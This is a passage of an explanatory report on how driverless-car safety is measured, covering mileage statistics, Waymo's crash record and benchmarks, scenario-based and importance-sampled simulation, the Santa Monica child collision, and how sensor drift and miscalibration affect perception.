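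The Poisson model fits a driverless fleet imperfectly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's assumptions, which include independent events and an expected number of events proportional to distance. A software update can break proportionality by changing the rate overnight. A fault that every car shares can break independence by causing a run of crashes, perhaps all on the first icy morning of winter. Strictly, then, the 272 million miles apply to one unchanged ADS in unchanged conditions.

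### Showing an improvement

A developer that wants to show its fleet is safer than human drivers, and not merely no worse, needs far more driving. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives the distance as:

*n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, which limits the risk of declaring a fleet safer when it isn't. The 0.842 corresponds to 80 percent power, so a fleet that is safer has an 80 percent chance of passing the test. For a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human one, λ₁ is 0.872 per 100 million miles, and the test requires about 11 billion miles. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, smaller improvements take many more miles to prove. An improvement of 5 percent would take 215 billion miles.

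| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20 percent, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

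Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. Their conclusion still holds, though fleets are now much bigger than the 100 cars they imagined. Waymo added about 50 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

Larger improvements take fewer miles to prove. Their formula relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when there are only a few deaths. Exact Poisson probabilities give about 570 million miles for a fleet whose true death rate is 80 percent below the human one. The fleet would pass if no more than two people died over that distance. A company of Waymo's size could show this within a couple of years, provided that the improvement is real and that people accept combining miles from many software releases.

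Engineers already use this kind of calculation for simpler systems. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, gives an example for automatic emergency braking, where the hazard is a false alarm that makes the car brake for no reason. Engineers divide the miles people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. They then require the system to go at least that far between false alarms. By the 3/*n* rule, a test fleet would have to drive three times that distance without a false alarm. Rear-end collisions are common enough to keep the distance manageable. Betschinske and colleagues note that the same method gives impractically long distances at higher levels of automation. They also reviewed ways to reduce test driving and found none that could fully replace it.

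### Why injuries can be compared sooner

The required distance falls in proportion to how common the event is. Americans report about 71 injuries for every death, so a test that needs 11 billion miles for deaths needs 161 million for injuries. The early fleets had not driven far enough to test even for injuries. Kalra and Paddock report that Virginia Tech researchers, who compared Google's record up to 2015, with its 11 crashes, against human driving, could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

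A low injury rate is good evidence of a low death rate only if the fleet's crashes are about as likely to be fatal as human drivers' crashes. There are reasons to expect them to be less deadly. An ADS eliminates drunk driving and phone use at the wheel, and developers can make it obey speed limits, which removes several of the main causes of fatal crashes.

But an ADS could also have a rare fault that makes it hit someone after hardly braking, as the Uber car did in Tempe. Suppose such a fault killed one person every 50 million miles. The fleet's death rate would be at least 2 per 100 million miles, almost twice the human rate. But the fault would add only 2 casualties per 100 million miles, compared with the 77 that human drivers cause, so a fleet could have this fault and still have an excellent injury record.

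### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the longest driverless record in the United States, and its own safety researchers have done most of the published analysis. In 2025 the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues covering 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat. They compared 11 types of crash with human benchmarks. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

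Harvey (2025), in *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, also reports an 85 percent reduction in suspected serious injuries. At the benchmark rate Waymo uses now, human drivers would have had about 12 crashes with such injuries in 56.7 million miles, so the reduction implies about two for Waymo. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 98 percent.

Waymo's safety data page now extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same areas and excludes freeways. Waymo plots its 95 percent confidence intervals as bars on charts. The intervals below are recalculated from crash counts, assuming the human crash rate is known exactly.

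| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

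These differences are too large to be due to chance. The result is also stable, since Waymo (2026) had reported almost the same percentages three months and 50 million miles earlier. The pedestrian row suggests that Waymo's cars are also safer for people on foot on these streets, which addresses the worry that a fleet could be safer on average while putting pedestrians at greater risk.

The benefit varies a lot by type of crash. Rear-end crashes, which make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, fell by only 48 percent. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against 13 expected, a difference that is not statistically significant. A single headline percentage would be a poor guide to deaths, because the more violent crashes cause a disproportionate share of them.

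Waymo does not report deaths separately, and it acknowledges that it has too few miles to find a statistically significant difference. The serious-injury row includes deaths, so it gives a rough upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes. That bound is about 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the row's three crashes was fatal, and about 2.9 if all three were. The national rate of 1.10 deaths is at the bottom of that range, so the record doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, although the other results make it likely.

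Because there are only three events, how Waymo counts them also matters. It uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious, and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If two or three unknown cases were reclassified as serious, the 95 percent figure would change noticeably, but this would not come close to erasing the difference.

### Is the comparison fair?

**Roads and hours.** Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so where the cars drive could easily decide the result. Waymo weights the benchmark by how much its cars drive in each part of a city. Quartz (2026) says the comparison is with human drivers on identical routes in the same period, which is a closer match than this method provides. The traffic counts are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day,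 even though its researchers have found that crash rates are higher late at night. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving late at night than human drivers do, as a taxi service plausibly would, the benchmark rate is too low and the cars look less safe than they are. The reverse is true if they do a smaller share.

A crude check is to compare Waymo's overall rate with the Phoenix rate, the lowest of the five. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate is still about 65 percent lower. Poor matching of roads could therefore explain some of the 82 percent difference, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

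The comparison also covers only surface streets that Waymo has mapped in advance, in cities with little snow. It does not cover freeways. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driving on them after three of its cars entered a closed construction zone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt, so the episode would not have appeared in crash statistics even if the comparison had included freeways.

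Federal rules require Waymo to report even trivial contact. In 41 percent of its reported crashes with other vehicles or fixed objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers seldom report such minor contact, so comparing all reported crashes would make Waymo look much worse than it is. Comparisons are useful only for crashes serious enough to cause an injury or deploy an airbag.

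Some human injury crashes also go unreported, about 32 percent by NHTSA's estimate, so Waymo raises the any-injury benchmark by nearly half. The estimate is national and may not suit these cities, but even without the correction the difference would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which if anything understates its advantage.

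Independent analysts can also easily make the mistake of comparing rates that count different things. Official tables usually count crashes, while a fleet's record counts its own vehicles that crashed. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, the tables show one crash in 200 miles, but counting vehicles gives two in 200 miles. In 2022, the national rates were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's record with the 1.9 figure makes the fleet look about 70 percent worse than it should.

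Waymo counts every crash in which one of its driverless cars hit something or was hit, including while stopped in the road, unless the car was parked in a valid space. This avoids arguments about blame, and it also includes crashes in which a Waymo is hit from behind because it stopped for no good reason. It leaves out crashes that a Waymo may have provoked without being touched, such as when it stops abruptly and the two cars behind it swerve into each other. Waymo excludes these because police data do not list untouched vehicles either. This keeps the two counts consistent, but it would miss a harm if robotaxis provoke such crashes more often than human drivers do.

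Insurance claims are another measure of safety, and claims against Waymo depend partly on who was liable. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25 million driverless miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when compared with human-driven cars built from 2018 to 2021, so the safety features of newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

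**Empty cars.** Nearly half of Waymo's California miles are driven with nobody inside to injure, as when a car is on its way to a pickup. This must make its injury figures look somewhat better. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is the right comparison for the effect on a city's roads today. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, careful friend would want a benchmark for sober, attentive drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate one because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

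### Many software versions in one total

The 271.3 million miles combine every release Waymo has used in driverless service. Waymo argues that smaller groups would give weaker statistics, and that researchers studying older safety technology routinely pool several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far.

The fleet's cumulative crash record is weak evidence that this month's software is safe. If a release doubled the rate of injury crashes and ran for four weeks before it was withdrawn, it would cover about 16 million miles at the fleet's recent pace and cause about 11 extra injury crashes. The published reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to 81 percent, and someone looking only at the total would probably miss the change.

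A large fleet can test a single software release for serious injuries using that release's crash record alone, but not for deaths. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark, so by the 3/*n* rule a release needs about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse. Waymo drives that in about four weeks. The same test for deaths would take well over a year, and the company will have replaced the software by then, probably several times. A small operator cannot complete even the serious-injury test in a useful time.

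All of this evidence also comes after people have been exposed to the risk. Waymo uses its crash record to check its safety case and uses other methods to decide on each release.

### Who has checked the figures

Peer reviewers examined the methods behind the 56.7-million-mile study, and Waymo says its research follows a checklist of good practice called RAVE. The checklist's lead author, Scanlon, is also an author of Waymo's studies. Similarly, Swiss Re's first insurance paper, on 3.8 million miles, shares two of its six authors with the 56.7-million-mile study. People with a stake in the company therefore chose the benchmark, the categories and the corrections, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

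Waymo has made outside checks easier than its competitors have. It publishes its mileage by area and the federal report number of every crash it counts, so a researcher can rerun its comparison with human drivers using other assumptions. The *Los Angeles Times* analyzed the federal data itself and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. That supports the trend but does not compare Waymo with human drivers. Any such analysis also depends on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage counts, although NHTSA can investigate if it suspects that reports are missing.

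### Disengagements

A company still testing with safety drivers has driven too few miles for any of these comparisons. For years outsiders judged such companies by their disengagements, when a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode, usually because the safety driver takes over. California required companies to report them, and the number of miles per disengagement looked like a measure of reliability.

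Disengagements were a bad measure of safety because they depend heavily on the instructions given to the drivers. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will record more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even though its testing will be safer. A company can also improve its figure by driving the same easy streets every day. A takeover that prevents a crash counts the same as one that only spares a passenger a wait behind a delivery van. The measure also can't be used for a driverless car, where nobody can take over.

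California dropped the requirement in 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed precautionary and routine interventions with dangerous ones. Companies must now report cases where a test driver takes over because of a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies had argued for this narrower measure, partly to avoid reporting harmless events.

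The new count should contain less noise, but it depends heavily on how companies interpret "malfunction". In Tempe the sensors worked and the software ran as Uber had designed it. If the safety driver had looked up in time and braked, a company could have argued that nothing had malfunctioned and left the takeover out. SOTIF is meant to find design weaknesses of this kind, and a regulator that wants to learn about them from test drives will have to make clear that they count as malfunctions.

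## Testing by scenario and simulation

Crash records arrive too late to help decide on a release, so developers deliberately create dangerous situations. A scenario describes a sequence of road situations and actions, such as a car cutting in ahead of the ADS and braking. In scenario-based testing, engineers run the software through a large, organised set of scenarios.

### From the operating domain to a crash rate

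Engineers choose test scenarios to fit the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive. If the ODD is city streets with a 30 mph limit in daylight, the tests need junctions, parked cars and cyclists but no freeway merges. Engineers collect common scenarios from driving logs and dangerous ones from crash records, including those of human drivers. Experts add situations that nobody has recorded yet, using methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

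Betschinske and colleagues describe three levels of detail for scenarios. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a car cuts in". A logical scenario turns the sentence into parameters with ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter, so it is the only one of the three that can be run.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure that outside testers could use. In *Part II* (2026), they apply it to Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software popular with researchers. Their cut-in scenario has two parameters: the gap between the cars when the other car starts to move over, and their difference in speed. They took realistic values from 11,701 cut-ins in a public dataset of recorded traffic. For each combination, they calculated how hard the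 ADS would have to brake and compared that with how hard human drivers brake when someone cuts in. They dropped the combinations that need almost no braking and those that need harder braking than any of the human drivers managed. From the rest they picked 36 cases, more densely in the difficult region. The software ran each case three times because it does not always behave identically, and a collision in any run meant failing the whole scenario.

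Simulation is the cheapest way to run such cases, and it puts nobody at risk of injury. Closed-track tests, with dummies on low robotic platforms, use real sensors, brakes and tyres, but the surroundings are much simpler than a street. Road driving has real surroundings, but engineers cannot choose what happens.

To turn the results into a crash rate, engineers multiply how often the vehicle meets each scenario by how often it fails in that scenario, then add the products.

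| Scenario (invented figures) | Times met per million miles | Share of runs that end in a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in closely | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle | 40 | 1 in 200 | 0.2 |
| An oncoming car crosses the centre line | 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.8 |

The software fails most often in the oncoming-car scenario, but that scenario adds least to the total. If the company used the same software in a district where people step out five times as often, the total would double to 1.6, even though every test result would stay the same.

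### What a list of scenarios can miss

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios that Liu and colleagues chose. It hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of runs when she crossed away from a crosswalk, and in none of 150 runs when she used one, a contrast that recalls Uber's software in Tempe. The testers favoured hard cases, so the 79 percent figure does not estimate how often Autoware would hit such a pedestrian in traffic. Some of the passes are doubtful. Autoware over-reacted in 81 percent of cases when a vehicle cut in, and a car that brakes harder than people expect may be hit from behind.

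The 14 scenarios include the types of collision that made up 63.3 percent of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. A junction crash counts towards that figure if the list includes a junction crash of the same type, even if the real one involved low sun, a broken signal and a driver waving someone through. Developers can therefore complete every test on such a list and still know little about the situations it leaves out.

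Tests can also miss failures within a listed scenario. Liu and colleagues claim 95 percent confidence from a few dozen cases by assuming that software that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. But Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that behaviour does not always change smoothly from one case to the next. The testers found an example when they ran Autoware through whole simulated laps. When another car edged in at a small roundabout, Autoware began to replan its path, and an error left it stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a grid of test cases could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the testers reported it.

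Betschinske and colleagues review a method that uses driving data to estimate the chance that a type of scenario exists but has not turned up yet. If new types still appear every week, many more probably remain. The researchers found no specific threshold in the literature for how much coverage is enough. More data also will not help if the fleet never collects it in the right places or conditions. For example, a fleet that stays in the depot when it snows will not record what happens in snow, even over many years.

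### Making rare failures common

Plain simulation has the same weakness as road driving, because most of it is uneventful. Suppose a simulated trip ends in a failure with probability *p*, which is one in a million. After *n* random runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is:

√((1 − *p*) / (*np*))

When a failure rate is estimated from random simulation runs, its relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. If one run in a million fails, a standard error of 10 percent therefore takes about 100 failures, or 100 million runs. The estimate would then fall within 10 percent of the true rate only about two times in three. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take nearly four times as many runs.

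Importance sampling gets the 100 failures sooner. The engineers alter the simulation so that failures occur in 1 percent of runs, 10,000 times too often, and count each one as a ten-thousandth of a failure. They then need only about 10,000 runs. In general, each run gets the weight:

*W* = *P* / *q*

Here *P* is the probability of that run's events in real traffic and *q* is their probability in the altered simulation. If simulated drivers run a red light at one crossing in 10, but real drivers do so at one in 10,000, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. The 10,000-run figure assumes the ideal case, in which every failure has the same weight. In practice the weights vary, so the estimate needs more runs.

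The correction is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If the simulation assumes that drivers run the light at one crossing in 10,000, but real drivers do so at one in 2,000, each resulting crash gets a fifth of the weight it should, and the estimated rate of such crashes is five times too low. More runs reduce the estimate's random error but don't correct this bias.

A subtler problem arises when engineers make the wrong events more frequent. Suppose half of the one-in-a-million failures have a cause that the altered simulation leaves at its natural frequency. In 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing at least one of these failures is about 1 in 200. Nearly every test would therefore put the failure rate at half its true value, with a misleadingly small estimated error. If one did appear, it would count as one full failure in 10,000 runs and make the estimate about a hundred times too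 high.

Deciding which events to amplify is therefore the difficult part. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to do this using reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding good outcomes. Such training is slow when almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so the researchers kept only the moments that mattered for safety in the training data. They report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

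The 2026 assessment, which Feng also co-wrote, builds on that work. It uses a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, with three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. At each moment the program scores the possible moves of every nearby vehicle by how likely a driver is to make them and how likely they are to cause a crash. It picks the vehicle with the highest score and makes its dangerous moves more frequent, while the others drive normally.

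Over about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles. That is about a thousand times the human rate they use, 3.00 per million miles. Besides the fault in the roundabout, the laps exposed two more weaknesses. Autoware kept going when it had right of way, even if another driver plainly wasn't going to stop. It also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software did not take traffic lights into account. The Autoware manual already listed the second weakness.

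This is good evidence that the method finds bad software, but Autoware was an easy test. It crashed about once every 330 miles, so plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. Software that crashed as rarely as people do would need about 33 million miles, and importance sampling would be properly tested only on software like that. The program also judges danger by how a human-like driver would cope, so it may not amplify situations that are hard for the software but easy for people. Its designers include some ordinary behaviour to limit this problem.

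The team also tried the procedure on the physical track. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed ten cases, five with a left-turning dummy car and five with a child-sized dummy crossing mid-block. If the ten were drawn at random from all such cases, these passes would still be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. For the whole-lap test, the team put a real Lincoln running Autoware on the empty track and surrounded it with simulated traffic. The Lincoln braked for a virtual car running a red light but still hit it. The 2025 preprint of the study already describes the Lincoln test, so these results are not for the newest software.

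### How much road driving this can save

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving, one of which is to accept less certainty. They consider it especially worthwhile to study the events that lead up to a failure, for example by splitting the failure into parts.

Suppose a developer has to show that its car's failures to brake for someone stepping out occur less than once per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, this takes 300 million miles without such a failure. But the car can fail this way only when someone steps out. If ordinary driving shows that people step out no more than once per 1,000 miles, the developer has to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 100,000 of those encounters, which takes 300,000 staged or simulated encounters without a failure. If the encounter rate and the failure rate are each shown with 95 percent confidence, the combined result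 has at least 90 percent confidence. This method takes far less testing, provided that the test encounters resemble the real ones.

| Other approaches | How they save driving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from near misses | Close calls are common, so engineers fit a curve to them and extend it to collisions | The answer depends heavily on how the engineers measure closeness |
| Relying on redundancy | If two sensor channels each miss an object once in 10,000 times, independently, both miss it once in 100 million | Both channels may share a flaw |
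| Replaying recorded drives | New software processes old sensor data, so the cars need not repeat the trip | A new sensor, or an old one in a new position, would have recorded something different |
| Giving credit for earlier versions | A good record lowers the amount of new evidence required | Small changes can alter behaviour a lot, and no standard method sets the credit |

Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted, fully worked-out procedure for any of the ten. Scenario testing will probably always depend on some road driving, because developers need road data to find scenarios, check their coverage and estimate how often each occurs.

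### What makes a simulator credible

**Sensors.** A simulator has to reproduce what the sensors would record, including glare, spray and weak radar returns. If the simulated cameras show a pedestrian just 0.2 seconds too early, a car travelling at 25 mph gains more than 2 metres to brake. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Autoware the exact position of every object. Their crash rate therefore reflects only Autoware's decisions, and their tests could not have produced the kind of perception failure that began the Tempe crash.

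**Other road users.** Simulated road users have to react to the automated driving system (ADS). Those in a replayed log only repeat their recorded movements, so if new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the car behind may drive straight through the ADS's vehicle. Liu and colleagues built a simulator in which drivers react, but each has a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They adjusted these chances until the simulated crashes resembled those in real crash statistics.

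After tuning, the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. Much of that agreement comes from the tuning, so it is weak evidence that the simulator would predict anything new. Tuning it on one city and predicting the crashes in another would be a harder test. The team also had no real measurements of speeds, traffic density and waits at lights to compare with the simulated ones. Failures to notice something cause about 41 percent of real crashes and bad decisions cause another 33 percent, but the simulator imitates bad decisions only indirectly.

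The most direct way to check a simulator is to stage an encounter with a dummy pedestrian on a track, rebuild it in the simulator and compare the results. Engineers should compare when the software first detected the dummy, when the car began to brake, where it stopped and whether it hit anything. If the simulated car stops 3 metres short of the dummy and the real one stops half a metre short, both pass, but in a slightly harder test the real car could hit the dummy while the simulated one still stops in time. The comparison should also include encounters that were not used to tune the simulator. A good match applies only to similar conditions, so agreement on a dry track does not make the simulator credible for rain.

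Since 2025, developers have increasingly used learned world models, which are neural networks that generate a scene and predict how it will change as the car moves. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) produces video for several cameras at once, and Waymo's World Model (2026) produces lidar data as well. They can create sensor input for situations that would be expensive or dangerous to stage, so they are useful for testing systems that go directly from camera images to a driving plan. Liu and colleagues see promise in such models but think the gap between simulation and reality has not yet been closed.

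A world model can produce realistic images of unrealistic behaviour. Driving recordings contain few crashes, so a model trained on them has the least data on the situations that matter most. The real-world frequency of a generated scene is also unknown, so a developer that wants a crash rate has to estimate *P* some other way. World models are therefore better suited to finding faults than to measuring risk, at least until someone has checked their output against matched real tests.

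### A model driver and the child in Santa Monica

Some collisions are unavoidable once a situation has developed, so a test needs a standard for how well the ADS should have performed. A reference-driver model sets that standard by simulating a competent human driver in the same situation. Waymo used such a model to defend its software after one of its cars hit a child.

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger was driving north past an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane, moved towards its front and ran out between it and a large SUV. The Waymo braked and struck her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. These are preliminary findings from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*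 (2026).

Waymo said that its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

To calculate such a figure, engineers reconstruct the scene from the car's recordings and replace the ADS with a simulated driver. This driver starts at the same place and speed and brakes after a response time that researchers estimate from how real people react in comparable emergencies. The engineers then calculate the speed at which the car would reach the pedestrian.

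A simplified calculation shows how much the impact speed depends on the response time. Suppose the car and the human both brake at 7 m/s². Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.3 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds, so Waymo's whole claimed advantage could come from braking 0.3 seconds sooner. A human who responded 0.1 seconds faster than the model would have hit her at about 12 mph, and one who responded 0.1 seconds slower at about 16 mph.

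An advantage of 0.3 seconds is plausible for a machine that monitors the road continuously, and it would have made a real difference to the child. But the comparison assumes that the human was already driving at 17 mph. If the model driver took 0.8 seconds to respond, they would have hit her at about 9 mph when travelling at 15 mph, and stopped about a metre short when travelling at 12 mph. A careful person who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of stopped cars outside a school might well have been driving at 12 mph.

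Liu and colleagues define behavioural safety as both how a vehicle reacts to danger and whether it avoids getting into danger. Waymo's figure covers only the reaction. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), the company said the car had performed exactly as planned. If so, the important question is whether the plan was cautious enough. A reference driver model can help answer that question only if it also includes how a careful person approaches a school. The legal standard of a "competent and careful driver" raises the same problem.

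Federal investigators are also examining the approach. On 28 January, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The NTSB has confirmed the 17 mph figure and found that the limit at that spot was 25 mph, though a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Its preliminary account gives neither an impact speed nor a probable cause, so it does not corroborate Waymo's figures of 6 and 14 mph. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* covers an NHTSA announcement of 9 November and mentions the Santa Monica investigation, but reports no outcome for it.

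## Sensors that drift, get dirty and age

Engineers usually run track tests and simulations with clean, well-aligned sensors. On a working robotaxi, sensors shift on their mounts, collect dirt and wear out. Most keep producing data as they get worse, which makes these faults harder to notice than a dead sensor. For example, a camera that has turned a fraction of a degree still takes sharp pictures, but the software estimates the position of everything in them slightly wrong.

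### What each sensor measures

Cameras record colour and fine detail, which help software tell a cyclist from a signpost, but they do not measure distance. Lidar measures distance directly by timing its laser pulses, though only a few pulses land on a distant object. Radar measures distance and speed even in darkness and fog but gives only coarse shapes, as *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes. An inertial unit measures the car's acceleration and turning, and a satellite receiver works out the car's position by timing satellite signals. The ADS uses both to track how the car has moved between sensor readings and where it is on the map.

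*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways cameras, lidar and radar degrade. The first three rows below draw on that list.

| Sensor | Ageing and drift | Weather and surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Scratched lens; dead pixels, some of them burnt out by lidar lasers | Low sun, raindrops, condensation, fog |
| Lidar | Weaker laser or detector, which shortens its range; worn rotating parts; leaking seals | Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses; wet asphalt returns few of them; mud blocks part of the view |
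| Radar | Weaker amplifier; failed antenna elements; a shifted mounting angle | Water or ice on the cover weakens the signal; reflections create ghost objects |
| Inertial unit | Small constant errors that change with temperature and add up over time | Strong vibration |
| Satellite receiver | Damaged antenna or cable | Buildings block or reflect the signals; tunnels cut them off; attackers can fake them |

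ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failing laser or a shifted mount, while fog falls under SOTIF because nothing has broken. Separate analyses can miss combinations of the two. For example, either age or fog alone may leave a lidar with enough range, but the two together may not.

Ageing is poorly documented. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors for railway crossings, warns that rotating lidar parts can wear or fail in extreme cold. It finds little long-term data on newer lidars with no moving parts.

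### How far a small error moves an object

Calibration gives the software the position and angle of each sensor on the car. Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cal or No Cal?* that temperature changes and vibration make these values drift. Replacing a sensor, bumper or windscreen can change them immediately.

If a sensor has turned sideways by 0.2 degrees (a yaw error), an object 100 metres ahead appears about 0.35 metres to one side (100 × tan(0.2°)). An American freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so a centred car 1.9 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. The error takes up more than a third of that margin. A car drifting towards the line could therefore appear to have crossed it, though a well-centred car would still appear to be in its lane.

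At 1 degree the displacement is 1.75 metres, and the car ahead appears to straddle the line. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) describes how the ADS may then mistake a car in its own lane for one in the neighbouring lane and fail to slow for it, or make the opposite mistake and brake for no reason.

Timing errors also make objects appear in the wrong place. At 30 metres per second (about 67 mph), a car travels 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds. If its software treats a reading as 50 milliseconds newer than it is, a stopped car ahead appears 1.5 metres further away than it really is. On a straight road, the car then has less room to brake than the software calculates, but the stopped car still appears in the correct lane. In a bend, the error can also make the stopped car appear in the wrong lane. A car turning at 20 degrees per second turns 1 degree in 50 milliseconds, so the late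 reading has the same effect as a sensor mounted 1 degree out of alignment.

A single timing correction may not suit every camera, because a rotating lidar sweeps past each camera's field of view at a different moment. In *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026), which describes a fixed roadside installation, the best delays for three cameras were 30, 50 and 65 milliseconds.

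Small errors matter more once the software combines data from different sensors, a step called sensor fusion. It often does this by projecting lidar points onto the camera image. A pedestrian is about half a metre wide, so if the lidar points shift by 0.35 metres, the software gives roughly 70 percent of her pixels the distance of whatever is behind her. It may then place her too far away, report two objects or discard the detection.

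Timing errors can have a similar result. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers delayed the lidar data by five frames while the camera images stayed current. The fusion software placed objects where they had been earlier and missed some altogether.

### What recent tests have measured

Many of these tests use nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Researchers add a fault to the recordings and compare the software's score before and after. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when the software finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

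In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used fusion program without retraining it. They blurred parts of the camera images to imitate a dirty lens and deleted lidar points at random to imitate fog or rain.

| Sensors in use | Sensor degraded | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | Cameras | 35.6 | 20.9 |
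| Lidar only | Lidar, heavily | 64.7 | 34.1 |
| Cameras and lidar | Cameras | 68.5 | 65.7 |
| Cameras and lidar | Lidar | 68.5 | 50.1 |

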